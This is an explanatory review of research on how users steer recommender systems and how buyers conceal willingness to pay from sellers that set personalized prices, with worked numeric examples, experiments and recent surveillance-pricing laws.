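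Cen and colleagues identify two reasons besides misspecification why users may need to steer. First, what users want changes in ways the platform cannot observe. For example, someone may want "junk" videos at some times and "healthy" ones at others. Second, the algorithm may use accurate information badly, such as by flooding the feed after a single click.

One proposed remedy is to offer several algorithms, such as personalized, chronological and trending feeds, so that users can pick the one that suits their mood and the platform doesn't have to guess. Cen and colleagues argue that this guarantees users at least the payoff they would get from a single algorithm. That holds if the original algorithm remains available unchanged and choosing takes little effort. But if the platform also learns from which feed users choose, they have to manage that choice too.

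Their other remedy is a feedback channel for users to report that recommendations don't suit them. Repeated complaints would show that the platform's models don't fit a user and might indicate how to improve them. Giving feedback has to be easy, and the platform has to act on it. Cen and colleagues argue for both remedies but do not test them.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) provides some theoretical support for feedback channels. In its model, users decide deliberately whether to start watching, but impulse determines how long they continue, and the platform maximizes viewing time. Suppose a tempting video is worth 0.8 to a user and a more useful one is worth 1, but the tempting one holds their attention twice as long, and other users' behavior makes the platform favor tempting videos by default. A user who skips a tempting video loses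 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later recommendation, so skipping is worthwhile only if the user's planning horizon is longer than five recommendations.

If the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it lowers the user's utility by 0.1, the user can press it and still watch nearly half of the tempting videos. This cuts the required horizon from 5 to 3.5. If pressing the button barely lowered utility, the horizon would fall to about 3. The button lets users send a signal while giving up less of what they enjoy, but they still need to plan ahead.

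### Users who do not know the algorithm

The game assumes that the user knows the platform's algorithm and its user models. Cen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects of steering worse, and leave the question to later work. This is sometimes right, as when the platform improves its models and can now find all 70 films the viewer likes. If the viewer still believes that clicking on a comedy will spoil the feed, they will keep ignoring comedies even though the platform has become trustworthy. But ignorance can also prevent steering, since someone who doesn't know that viewing time counts has no reason to manage it.

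Publishing an algorithm gives users only part of the knowledge the model assumes they have. PPC Land reports that Elon Musk promised to update X's published code every four weeks, with notes on the changes. But the system relies on a neural network adapted from the Grok-1 language model, so users can't learn from the code how a particular click will change their feed. Published code can still be useful. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's earlier release showed that "not interested" feedback carried a high weight, so marking unwanted posts was worth the effort.

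Research that drops the assumption of full knowledge has mostly concerned strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favorable decision such as a loan. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who must learn a hidden decision rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error caused by hiding the rule, and gives a condition under which publishing the rule is better. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing partial but truthful information can also improve accuracy, by helping qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds many conditions under which a firm gains from transparency but users may not.

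These results suggest that a platform could benefit from partly explaining how its feed works. They are not conclusive for recommenders, because a loan applicant wants the loan whether or not they qualify, while the film viewer wants recommendations that suit them.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a setting closer to recommenders, where users don't need to understand the algorithm. They click less when they notice their opinions drifting too far from where they started. In simulations, these users did better, for most recommendations, than users who clicked at a fixed rate. But the platform earned the most from users who clicked at a fixed rate, so the mutual gain in the film example does not extend to this kind of steering.

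## New users who must show which group they belong to

The platform in the film example fitted one user to a fixed set of models. Under collaborative filtering, what the system infers from a click also depends on who else clicks. This gives people with unusual tastes another reason to steer the system, since it may otherwise mistake them for members of a larger group.

The problem is sharpest during the *cold start*, the period when a recommender knows little about a new user and shows a range of content to learn more. Haupt and colleagues model it in three steps:

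1. The system commits to a policy, a rule that turns each possible record of consumption into a recommendation.
2. A new user of hidden type arrives. The type gives the probability θⱼ that the user likes an item of kind *j*. The user chooses a probability *a*ⱼ of consuming each kind, and the system counts what they consume.
3. The system applies its rule to the counts and recommends one kind of content from then on.

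The counts are noisy. The number of items of kind *j* that a user consumes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events, with mean *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ measures how often the system shows that kind. Two users with the same plan can therefore leave different records. As in the film example, a liked item is worth 1, a disliked one costs 1, and skipping is worth nothing. The expected payoff from kind *j* during the cold start is

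> *p*ⱼ × (2 min(θⱼ, *a*ⱼ) − *a*ⱼ)

This is highest when *a*ⱼ equals θⱼ, meaning that the user consumes exactly what they like. The recommender and the user always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest.

Haupt and colleagues prove that people will steer if they care enough about later recommendations. They assume that the system recommends at least two kinds of content, that no user is indifferent between them, and that every user likes some but not all items of each kind. Their result doesn't imply that every group will steer.

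The researchers compare two kinds of system. The first treats consumption as a direct sign of preference, so if a group never consumes something, the system infers that the group dislikes it. The researchers call the result a naive platform equilibrium. The second accounts for how users will respond when it chooses its policy, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after an economic model in which one side moves first. Total welfare is at least as high with the second system, since it could always choose the first system's policy. But the second system requires the true distribution of tastes, which is hard to learn when users steer.

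In the paper's main example, minority users consume everything associated with their group, including items they dislike, and skip all mainstream content, even though they like most of it. The published calculation has errors. Its formula makes the minority more than half of the population, and under its stated policy, skipping mainstream content is enough to identify a minority user, so users gain nothing by consuming items they dislike. In a slightly different example, minority users steer the system both by consuming items they dislike and by skipping items they like.

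### Pop fans and folk fans

Suppose a music service has 100 new users, 70 pop fans and 30 folk fans. Pop fans like every pop song and no folk songs. Folk fans like 90 percent of folk songs and 60 percent of pop songs. The service plays each user one pop song and one folk song, then a feed of ten songs that are either all pop or all folk. It records one reaction in a hundred incorrectly. On average, a folk fan will enjoy nine songs in a folk feed and six in a pop feed. A pop fan will enjoy no songs in a folk feed and all ten in a pop feed.

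If everyone is naive, the log shows about 16 folk fans playing both songs and, because of errors, fewer than one pop fan on average. The service does best by giving a folk feed to anyone who seems to have played the folk song, whether or not they played the pop song. A folk fan who dislikes the folk song then does better to play it anyway, because they lose 1 now and gain almost 3 later.

Suppose that folk fans also start skipping the pop song, perhaps because they fear that it will count against them. Records that show someone playing both songs now come only from log errors, and 70 percent of those records belong to pop fans. A service that relies on its records will therefore give a pop feed to anyone whose record shows both songs. The folk fans' fear has become justified, because those who like the pop song now have to skip it to keep the folk feed.

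| What folk fans do | Who gets a folk feed | Folk fan's payoff | Pop fan's payoff | Total for 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play only what they like | Anyone who played the folk song | 10.18 | 10.90 | 1,068 |
| Always play the folk song, and play the pop song if they like it | Anyone who played the folk song | 10.37 | 10.90 | 1,074 |
| Always play the folk song and always skip the pop song | Only those who played the folk song and skipped the pop song | 9.74 | 11.00 | 1,062 |

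Playing a folk song the user dislikes is worthwhile for everyone taken together, because it gives the service useful information for a small loss of enjoyment. Skipping the pop song gives up enjoyment without adding information, because playing the folk song has already shown which group the user belongs to.

Both patterns of steering are equilibria, so a service that doesn't account for steering could end up with either. A service that anticipates steering could announce that playing the pop song will not count against anyone who played the folk song. Folk fans who believed this would play the pop songs they like. But the service would have to keep its promise at the start, when most people who have played both songs are still pop fans.

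### Why shared aims are not enough

The service aims to give each folk fan the feed that fan wants, but it learns about each fan from the behavior of the whole group. When one fan skips a pop song to look more like a folk fan, the service becomes slightly more likely to classify other folk fans as pop fans when they play pop, an effect that no individual fan has a reason to consider.

Haupt and colleagues prove a general version for populations with two types of user and a system that assumes people consume what they like. Each member of a group whose members steer could keep behaving the same way and do at least as well if the rest of the group consumed only what they liked. In the music example, a folk fan could then also play the pop song, and their payoff would rise from 9.74 to 10.37.

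Steering can also hide what the groups have in common. In Haupt and colleagues' example, both groups like nearly all mainstream content, so a system could recommend it to everyone with very little loss to the majority and none to the minority. But minority users never consume mainstream content, so a system that treats consumption as a direct sign of preference will infer that they dislike it.

The way a well-meaning system handles small samples can also give people a reason to mislead it. In *The Model Selection Curse*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2018) study a statistical program that predicts what suits a person from data about other people and ignores any trait whose apparent effect is too small. Suppose the ideal video length is 10 minutes for most people and 11 for those with a certain trait. The program has one observation of each group's ideal length, and each observation is 1 minute too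 low with probability three-quarters and 3 minutes too high otherwise. It uses the trait only if the observations differ by at least 4 minutes, which happens only when it observes 14 minutes for people with the trait and 9 for the others. In that case, a person with the trait gets a video 3 minutes too long if they admit it and 2 minutes too short if they deny it. In all other cases the answer makes no difference, so denying the trait is better. Eliaz and Spiegler show that honesty is optimal in their model if the errors are symmetric.

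### Why minorities have more at stake

Noise hurts small groups even when nobody tries to steer the system. Suppose 10 of 100 users belong to a minority, and each user's record points to the correct group four times out of five. Then 8 minority users and 18 majority users will have records that point to the minority. A recommender designed to satisfy as many people as possible will ignore those records and give everyone the majority's content.

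*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) analyzes this kind of recommender and shows that if errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, minority users get their preferred content less often as the errors grow. The disadvantage can disappear or reverse if the minority's records are more accurate than the majority's. Steering is one way to make them more accurate. Haupt's doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), suggests that accuracy may differ because users go to some trouble to reduce errors.

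*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reaches a similar conclusion about collaborative filtering. If a recommender tolerates enough error to ignore the minority's tastes altogether, and users rate items honestly, it shows every majority user their favorite item but shows minority users popular items they don't like.

Interviews suggest that members of social minorities try to influence their feeds. In *Taming TikTok*, Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues interviewed ten TikTok users who were Black, Indigenous or people of color. Eight tried to shape their feeds by engaging with content they wanted, and nine deliberately disengaged from content they did not want. CU Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok* describes a study of 16 people, including a Black student who had reached "gay TikTok" but found it mostly white. She could not find a way to reach a feed for people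 who were both Black and gay. Neither study had a comparison group, so they cannot show that minority users steer more than others. In the model, whether a group is a minority depends only on how many users share its taste, so a social minority may not count as one.

### Three ways to reduce the cost

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes a platform could make without knowing everyone's true preferences. They analyze the changes mathematically but do not test them on a real platform.

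The platform could give minority users more weight than their share of the user base, for example by adding copies of their data when it trains the recommender. Suppose folk fans are skipping all pop songs, and the music service starts treating them as just over half of its users. It would then give a folk feed to people logged as playing both songs or neither. Folk fans could safely play the pop song again. But because of log errors, about 1.4 of the 70 pop fans would now get a folk feed, compared with almost none before. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, the favored group can gain during the cold start or from later recommendations. They treat these gains separately, and acknowledge that total welfare may fall because the system misclassifies more of the other users. The platform also needs some idea of who belongs to the minority, so that it knows which data to copy.

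With an *automatic incognito mode*, a system would ignore what users do with content that nearly everyone likes, and would tell them so. If the music service ignored plays of the pop song, anyone who played the folk song would get a folk feed. A folk fan's payoff would rise from 9.74 to 10.37, and a pop fan's would fall from 11.00 to 10.90. Folk fans would still play folk songs they dislike, because those plays would still count.

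Ignoring some behavior leaves the system with less evidence. A new user who sees no minority content during the cold start can reveal their tastes only by skipping mainstream content, and incognito mode would remove that signal. In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority users then enjoy the cold start more but get worse recommendations later. Ignoring the wrong content can also lower welfare, although the researchers state that a commitment to ignore some consumption can't create equilibria with lower welfare. If the music service ignored the folk song as well, everyone would get a pop feed and a folk fan's payoff would fall to 7.5. The platform therefore needs to know which content reveals little about users, and users have to believe that it ignores their behavior on that content.

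Spotify has a related feature that listeners operate themselves. Its help page *exclude playlists or tracks from your taste profile* explains that someone who plays music to fall asleep can stop it from affecting their personalized playlists. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes how Spotify's engineers built the feature into the systems that summarize each listener's taste, so that each exclusion would affect search, radio and other recommendations together. An automatic mode would save listeners from having to choose what to exclude. It would also come with a stronger promise, since Spotify says in general terms only that excluded listening will have "less impact" on recommendations.

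The remaining proposal is to choose different content for the cold start. The ideal item is one that its intended audience almost always likes and others do not, so that people can reveal their tastes by choosing what they enjoy. If the music service opened with a folk song that every folk fan likes, and ignored the pop song, no folk fan would have to play a disliked song. Their payoff would rise from 10.37 to 10.57 without affecting pop fans. Replacing the pop song with a second folk song would also provide more information, but each of the 70 pop fans would lose a song they like. Haupt and colleagues expect such conflicts between enjoyable and informative content to be typical. Their proof that more informative content improves later recommendations assumes that users consume only what they like, so it doesn't show how steering would change with the content. The platform must also know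 what each group likes before it can pick the right songs.

### When the system never stops learning

In this model, users can influence the system only during the cold start. Haupt and colleagues separate learning from recommending to make the incentives easier to see, and acknowledge that real recommenders do both at once. If the music service kept learning, folk fans might have to continue skipping pop songs after the cold start to keep their folk feed. Participants in the study described by CU Boulder felt that one unusual click, or watching the wrong video for too long, could change their feeds significantly. Ellen Simpson, who led the study, said people had to be "constantly vigilant".

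In Shirali's model, the algorithm updates its estimate of a user's type after every interaction, and its default recommendations depend on how many users each type has and how they behave. If a type is too small to outweigh the others, its members need to plan ahead to get useful videos instead of tempting ones. If the type is large enough, its members' refusal to watch tempting videos makes the algorithm offer useful ones from the start, even to members who do not plan ahead.

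Group size therefore matters in this model too, but for somewhat different reasons. Shirali's algorithm maximizes engagement rather than users' satisfaction, and users commit to a way of behaving before the algorithm responds, which reverses the order in Haupt and colleagues' model. Part of the burden on small groups in his model comes from the conflict between engagement and satisfaction, so his results do not show how much small groups would have to steer a recommender that maximized their satisfaction and kept learning indefinitely.

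## Buyers who hide what they would pay

Listeners who steered the music service wanted it to learn their tastes, because it was trying to give them the right feed. A buyer may instead want to hide what they would pay from a seller that sets personal prices, to avoid being charged more. *Behavior-based price discrimination* means charging customers different prices based on their past behavior, such as what they bought, refused or looked at. Buyers who know about it can turn down a price they would gladly pay, wait for a better one, or browse for things they don't want.

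### The ratchet effect

Economists studied this problem in factories before they studied it in shops. In a planned economy, a planner gives each factory a production target and raises the target when the factory does well. Suppose a factory can make up to 120 units a month and has a target of 100. It earns a bonus for every unit above the target, and each month's output becomes the next month's target. If the factory makes 120 units in January, it earns a bonus on 20 units and then has to work at full capacity for the rest of the year to meet its target. If it makes 100 units a month until December and then 120, it earns the same bonus for much less work.

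In the *ratchet effect*, people hold back good performance, or hide how much they would pay, because revealing it would lead to harsher terms later. Martin Weitzman modeled ratcheting targets in 1980. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole (1985) and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole (1988) studied planners and regulators who deal repeatedly with a firm whose costs they don't know. In *Turning the Ratchet*, Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025) credit these later models with showing how severely the effect limits what the firm reveals. They give the example of a worker who hides their ability because they expect a manager who discovers it to assign more work or cut the rate of pay.

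Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole (1988) applied the idea to a seller who deals with the same buyer repeatedly. Curtis Taylor (2004) and Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian (2005) studied sellers who set prices from records of past purchases. The difficulty in each case is that whoever sets the terms cannot commit to future ones. The planner would get more output from the factory in January by promising not to change the target, but would want to break that promise in February.

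### Two purchases from one seller

*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) uses a two-period model to show how much the ratchet effect can cost a seller. In each period, a single seller offers a buyer one unit of a good that costs the seller nothing to supply. The buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and is the same in both periods, and only the buyer knows it. Money is worth as much in the second period as in the first, and the seller cannot commit to a second-period price in advance.

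In the second period there is no future to influence, so the buyer accepts any price up to their value. In the first, suppose the seller asks *p* and strategic buyers accept only if their value is at least some threshold *t*. The threshold follows in three steps:

1. After a refusal, the seller knows that the value is below *t*. The best price for a value spread evenly between 0 and *t* is *t*/2.
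2. After a purchase, the seller knows that the value is at least *t*. If *t* is one-half or more, the best price is *t* itself, since a higher one would lose too many sales.
3. A buyer whose value is exactly *t* gains *t* − *p* by accepting now, and nothing later. By refusing, they gain nothing now and *t*/2 later. The two are equal when *t* = 2*p*.

A strategic buyer therefore accepts only if the good is worth at least twice its price to them. The seller's expected revenue over the two periods is

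> *p*(1 − 2*p*) + 2*p*(1 − 2*p*) + *p* × *p* = 3*p* − 5*p*²

The first term is revenue from first-period sales. The second is from selling to the same buyers again at 2*p*, and the third is from selling at *p* to buyers with values between *p* and 2*p*, who refused at first. Revenue is highest at *p* = 0.3, where the seller charges 0.6 after a purchase and 0.3 after a refusal, and earns 0.45.

A buyer who values the good at 0.5 refuses the opening price of 0.3, although accepting would gain them 0.2, and gains the same amount a period later. If everyone who valued it at 0.5 or more accepted instead, the seller would charge only 0.25 after a refusal, so this buyer would do better to refuse. Economists call such refusals *strategic demand reduction*.

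The table compares this result with three others. Naive buyers accept any price up to their value, so the seller can open at 0.57 and cut the price for those who refuse. A seller who can commit does best against strategic buyers by promising not to learn from their choices and charging 0.50 in both periods. In the last row, the seller is a misspecified learner that mistakes strategic buyers for naive ones.

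| Situation | Opening price | Price after a purchase | Price after a refusal | Seller's revenue | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Seller promises a fixed price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Strategic buyers, no promise | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Strategic buyers mistaken for naive ones | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

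Being able to learn earns the seller 0.07 more if buyers are naive and 0.05 less if they are strategic. Strategic buyers benefit because the seller can't commit to its prices in advance. Compared with a fixed price of 0.50, buyers with a value above 0.3 do better, and no buyer does worse.

A buyer's value may also change between purchases, in which case each purchase reveals less about the next and buyers have less to hide. Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, still find that a seller who cannot commit earns no more by reacting to purchases than by posting all prices in advance, as long as buyers with a high value now tend to have a high value later. A seller who could commit would reward a purchase with a lower price next time, but one who cannot is tempted to charge more, because the purchase is evidence of a high value.

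Buyers can also reveal information by refusing an offer. In Loginova and Taylor's *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (2006), some buyers turn down even a cheap offer to prove that the good is worth little to them at the moment. The seller may respond with an opening price below the buyer's lowest possible value. Every buyer accepts that price, so the seller learns nothing from the sale.

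### When only some buyers plan ahead

Patel and colleagues focus mainly on mixed populations, in which the seller can't tell strategic buyers from naive ones. As long as fewer than about 63 percent of buyers are strategic, the seller prices for the naive ones by opening high and cutting the price after a refusal. Strategic buyers hold out for the cut, so revenue falls as their share grows. By Patel and colleagues' formula, the seller earns less than the 0.50 from a fixed price once about 37 percent of buyers are strategic.

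When about 63 percent of buyers are strategic, the seller switches to opening low and raising the price after a purchase, as it would if everyone were strategic. Revenue there is about 0.44, the lowest for any mixture. It rises to 0.45 as strategic buyers replace the remaining naive ones. In this range, replacing some strategic buyers with naive ones lowers revenue, even though each naive buyer still brings in more than a strategic one.

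The loss occurs because naive buyers make a refusal stronger evidence of a low value. If the opening price is 0.3 and all buyers are strategic, a buyer who refuses could have any value up to 0.6. Naive buyers refuse only if their value is below 0.3, so when some buyers are naive, the seller is tempted to cut the price further after a refusal. This makes a strategic buyer's bluff more convincing, and the seller has to open lower to win the same customers.

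Patel and colleagues prove that, for many other distributions of buyers' values, revenue also falls when a few naive buyers join an otherwise strategic population. They attribute the loss to the seller's inability to commit. When the seller in the same model can commit, adding strategic buyers only reduces revenue.

### Longer relationships

In a long relationship, a single purchase can raise the price of many later ones, so buyers have more reason to hold back. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, describe a seller who offers the same customer a fresh fish every day for *n* days. If the customer's value is again uniform between 0 and 1, a seller who commits to charging 0.5 every day earns *n*/4 on average. Drawing on Hart and Tirole and on Klaus Schmidt (1993), they explain that a seller who cannot commit charges the lowest possible price on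 all but the last few days, so total revenue stays about the same however large *n* is.

A seller who promises only not to raise the price after a purchase, as in a one-year phone contract, can recover part of the loss. Devanur and colleagues show that revenue over *n* days then grows roughly as the square root of *n*/2. Over 100 days that is about 7, compared with 25 under full commitment.

If the relationship has no fixed end and buyers are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the fish away every day. Accepting any positive price would lead the seller to charge a prohibitive price from then on, so every buyer refuses, and the seller never learns anything about the buyer.

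Patel and colleagues show that even a tiny share of naive buyers rules out this no-learning equilibrium, since the seller could charge a small price every day and the naive buyers would pay it. In their example, a buyer's value is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 20, and a payment in the next period is worth two-thirds of the same payment now. The seller opens at a price of 2, which only buyers with a value of 20 accept. They pay 10 from then on, while everyone who refused pays 1. Buyers with a value of 20 gain the same discounted total, 38, whether they accept or refuse the opening price, and in equilibrium they accept.

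The seller earns about 8.7 in this equilibrium, compared with 3 in the no-learning equilibrium, where it charges everyone 1 forever, and 20 with commitment. With two periods, naive buyers can make a strategic buyer's bluff more convincing, but with no fixed end, they rule out the outcome in which the seller learns nothing.

Patel and colleagues extend the example to a general guarantee for the seller, but the guarantee requires two further conditions on the equilibrium and is weak when buyers are very patient. The equilibrium in the example also exists without any naive buyers. The theory therefore allows very different revenues and doesn't determine which outcome a real market would reach.

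### Promises, anonymity and segments

A seller can gain by promising to use only some of its information. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-income shopper who buys the cheaper of two water bottles to avoid looking rich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of shoppers would pay 10 for a later product, the rest would pay 6, and posing as a low payer costs 1.

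If the seller always uses the signals it observes, half of the high payers disguise themselves in equilibrium, and the seller earns no more than the 7.50 per shopper it could earn by ignoring signals and charging everyone 10. But if it commits to using signals for only a random quarter of shoppers, a disguise has a one-in-four chance of saving 4, so its average saving just equals its cost. High payers then have no reason to disguise themselves, and the seller earns about 7.88 per shopper.

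Shoppers have to believe the promise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a data broker could publish how often each seller requests data, and show that a reputation based on past prices can also work. Ekmekci and colleagues find a similar remedy for employers and large retailers that deal with many workers or suppliers. If everyone can see that the company has broken a promise to one of them, the others will stop revealing information. This remedy works less well for personal prices because shoppers seldom see what others pay.

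An option to buy anonymously can help the seller, even though it seems to protect buyers. *The Value of Anonymous Option* (Li and Zhang, 2025) studies a seller who learns exactly how much any customer who agrees to share their data would pay, and charges them that amount in a second period. Without an anonymous option, the customers the seller doesn't recognize in that period would all pay fairly little. The seller therefore charges them a low price, and some people delay their first purchase to get it.

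When customers can buy anonymously and don't mind sharing data very much, they fall into three groups. Those who value the product most buy anonymously, those in the middle accept a discount for their data, and those who value it least don't buy. The customers the seller doesn't recognize in the second period then include some who value the product highly, so the seller keeps the price high and nobody gains by waiting. Li and Zhang show that the seller's profit rises, while buyers as a whole can end up worse off. Anonymity benefits the customers who value the product most but raises the price for others.

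Buyers do better when they can switch freely between groups that the seller prices separately. The video game store Steam, for example, sets prices by region, and some customers use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a cheaper one. Kuang, Li and colleagues ask which divisions of a market would remain stable if everyone could switch groups at no cost, in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2022, revised 2026). They call a division strategy-proof if no single buyer can gain by switching, given that the seller would adjust its prices.

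Suppose 60 buyers would pay 10 for a product and 40 would pay 5. A single price of 10 earns the seller 600, and a single price of 5 earns 500. Now suppose the seller prices two segments separately. One contains all 40 low payers and 40 of the high payers, and the other contains the remaining 20 high payers. In the mixed segment, prices of 5 and 10 both earn 400, so the seller loses nothing by charging 5. It charges 10 in the other segment and earns 600 in total, the same as with a single price of 10. If one more high payer moved into the mixed segment, a price of 10 would earn 410 there and a price of 5 only 405. The seller would then raise the price to 10, and the buyer would gain nothing by moving.

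Kuang and colleagues prove that under every strategy-proof division, the seller earns exactly what it would earn from one price for everyone, and no buyer does worse than under that price. In the example, 40 high payers save 5 each. The result assumes that switching is free and that the seller charges one price within each segment, so it does not protect buyers from a seller who can price each person separately.

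### Can people outwit a pricing model?

All these models assume that buyers know what the seller learns from their behavior. Real sellers may rely on scores that combine many past purchases, and buyers often can't see these scores. In a model of such scores by Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas (2020), strategic consumers buy less to lower their score. According to the summary of the results in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024), pricing by purchase history harms naive consumers and benefits strategic ones who can see their scores, but it can harm strategic consumers who can't.

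Bó and colleagues tested how well people cope with more and less obvious links between their behavior and the price. The product was a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning £5. First, 804 Americans answered two questionnaires for a fixed fee and then chose at which prices they would buy the ticket. One questionnaire asked ten questions about risk, on topics such as investments, smoking and amusement parks. The other asked for ratings of ten film genres. The researchers used the answers to build two models of willingness to pay. Taste in films has some predictive value because it is related to personality and gender, which are related to attitudes to risk.

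In the main experiment, 302 new participants answered the risk questions and 301 rated the films. They read beforehand that a statistical model built from real people's answers would set their ticket price, but learned nothing else about the model. Each model could set the price at £1.09, £1.85 or £2.09. Before seeing their price, participants could pay £0.10 to hide their answers and get a standard price of £1.85.

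| Result | Risk questions | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted answers, compared with the first group | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Distorted answers, compared with people told that the price was fixed | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Change in predicted willingness to pay | £0.09 lower | no clear change |
| Average price set by the model | £1.93 | £2.01 |
| Paid to hide their answers | 31.1 percent | 23.2 percent |
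| Correct choices among those who did not pay to hide them | 67 percent | 24 percent |

Bó and colleagues counted an answer as distorted if its average, spread or distribution differed significantly between groups. With three tests on each of ten questions, chance alone could easily produce one or two significant differences, so the film results show almost no distortion.

The comparison with people told the price was fixed is more reliable than the first comparison. The first comparison group differed in average age from participants in the main experiment and did not know while answering that they could buy a lottery ticket. Bó and colleagues therefore recruited about 150 more people for each questionnaire and told them the ticket's price was already set. Fewer answers counted as distorted in this comparison, perhaps partly because the groups were smaller. It confirmed that people lowered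 their predicted willingness to pay through their answers to the risk questions but not through their film ratings.

Most of the clear shifts in average answers to the risk questions made people look more cautious. For example, participants more often said they would sell an investment that had lost 14 percent of its value. But they also reported expecting higher income growth, which went with a higher willingness to pay in the first group. This mistake didn't raise their prices because the final model left out that question.

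Fewer people paid for privacy when the model used film ratings than when it used risk questions. The researchers had expected more to pay, since film ratings are harder to manipulate. Of those who left their film ratings visible, about three-quarters faced the top price of £2.09. Hiding the ratings would have saved them £0.14 on a ticket even after the fee. Bó and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people assumed film ratings would hardly affect the price. People also considered the risk questions more sensitive (3.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.6 for the film ratings), so some may have paid to keep their answers private rather than to get a better price.

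Shoppers rarely get such a clear warning that their answers will set a price. The experiment therefore shows what people can do when they know about the pricing model, but it is little evidence of how often they do it in shops. It also involved only one purchase, so participants' answers could not affect later prices.

A laboratory experiment by Adrian Hillenbrand and Svenja Hippel (2019) comes closer to the ratchet effect. As Bó and colleagues describe it, participants wanted a suitable product at a good price, but searching for it could reveal information that led to a higher price. Participants understood this. Hiding their preferences gave them a chance of paying less, but could leave them with a less suitable product or no purchase at all.

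Explaining an algorithm doesn't necessarily help people manage it. Bó and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jeanne Hagenbach and Aurélien Salas (2024), in which participants could hide some of their answers to stop an algorithm from guessing another one. Participants chose poorly, and those who received an explanation of how the algorithm worked made the best choice less often than those who didn't.

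### Personalized prices and the law

It is unclear how common personal prices are. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that online shoppers are increasingly unlikely to see the same price as everyone else. But Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026) notes that public evidence is limited, even though many people believe that grocery stores, airlines and ride-sharing companies use personal data to set prices. In one known case, a San Francisco news outlet found that the same New York hotel rooms cost less when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest.

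Shoppers can easily influence some of the data that companies use to set prices. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, describes a preliminary January 2025 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The report found that grocers, clothing companies and others were using outside firms to help set individual online prices. The inputs included shoppers' locations, browsing histories and how long they left items in a virtual cart. A shopper who knows this can appear to hesitate, just as buyers in the two-period model refuse the opening price.

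Several US states and cities have banned the practice, which critics call surveillance pricing. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026), and Smalley reports that Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws. Seattle followed in October. On November 12, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The mayor welcomed the vote, and in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, the privacy group EPIC urged him to sign the bill. The New York state legislature passed a similar bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

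The federal government has concentrated on disclosure. In August 2026, the FTC proposed a policy requiring companies that set personal prices to say so clearly and list the types of data they use. Its chairman said the agency lacks the authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

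Disclosure could help buyers who would otherwise overlook a relevant kind of data, as many participants in the film treatment seem to have done. But a list of data types would not tell them how each one affects the price or show them their own score, which strategic consumers need in Bonatti and Cisternas's model.

In the two-period model, a ban would hold the seller to a fixed price of 0.50, and buyers would gain 0.25 on average whether they were naive or strategic. Without the ban, naive buyers gain an average of 0.22 and strategic buyers 0.33. The ban would reduce the seller's revenue if buyers were naive but raise it if they were strategic, in the second case because the law would bind the seller to a price it could otherwise change.

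New York City's bill exempts loyalty programs and other genuine, transparent discounts. A discount that rewards earlier purchases gives buyers no reason to hold back, and it resembles the pricing that a seller with full commitment would choose in Banchio and Yang's model. But a discount for shoppers who abandon their carts rewards them for hiding their interest.

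## Decoy activity and other ways of hiding tastes

A shopper who hides an interest usually wants a lower price. Other people want a company to know less about them, regardless of how it would use the information. They can avoid actions that reveal their tastes, split their activity across accounts so that no single record shows all of it, or add false or misleading activity that makes their true activity harder to interpret. Adding such decoys is called *obfuscation*.

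### How each tactic changes an estimate

Suppose a search engine tries to work out which users have diabetes, and records only whether each user searched for something about the disease in a given week. One user in ten has it. With invented numbers, people with diabetes make such a search in 80 percent of weeks and other people in 10 percent. After a week with a search, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the user has diabetes at

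> (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

After a week without one, the probability is 0.02.

Someone with diabetes who withholds these searches gets the lower estimate but goes without the information. Withholding also works less well the more people do it. If nobody with diabetes ever searched for it, a week without a search would raise the estimate slightly, to 0.11.

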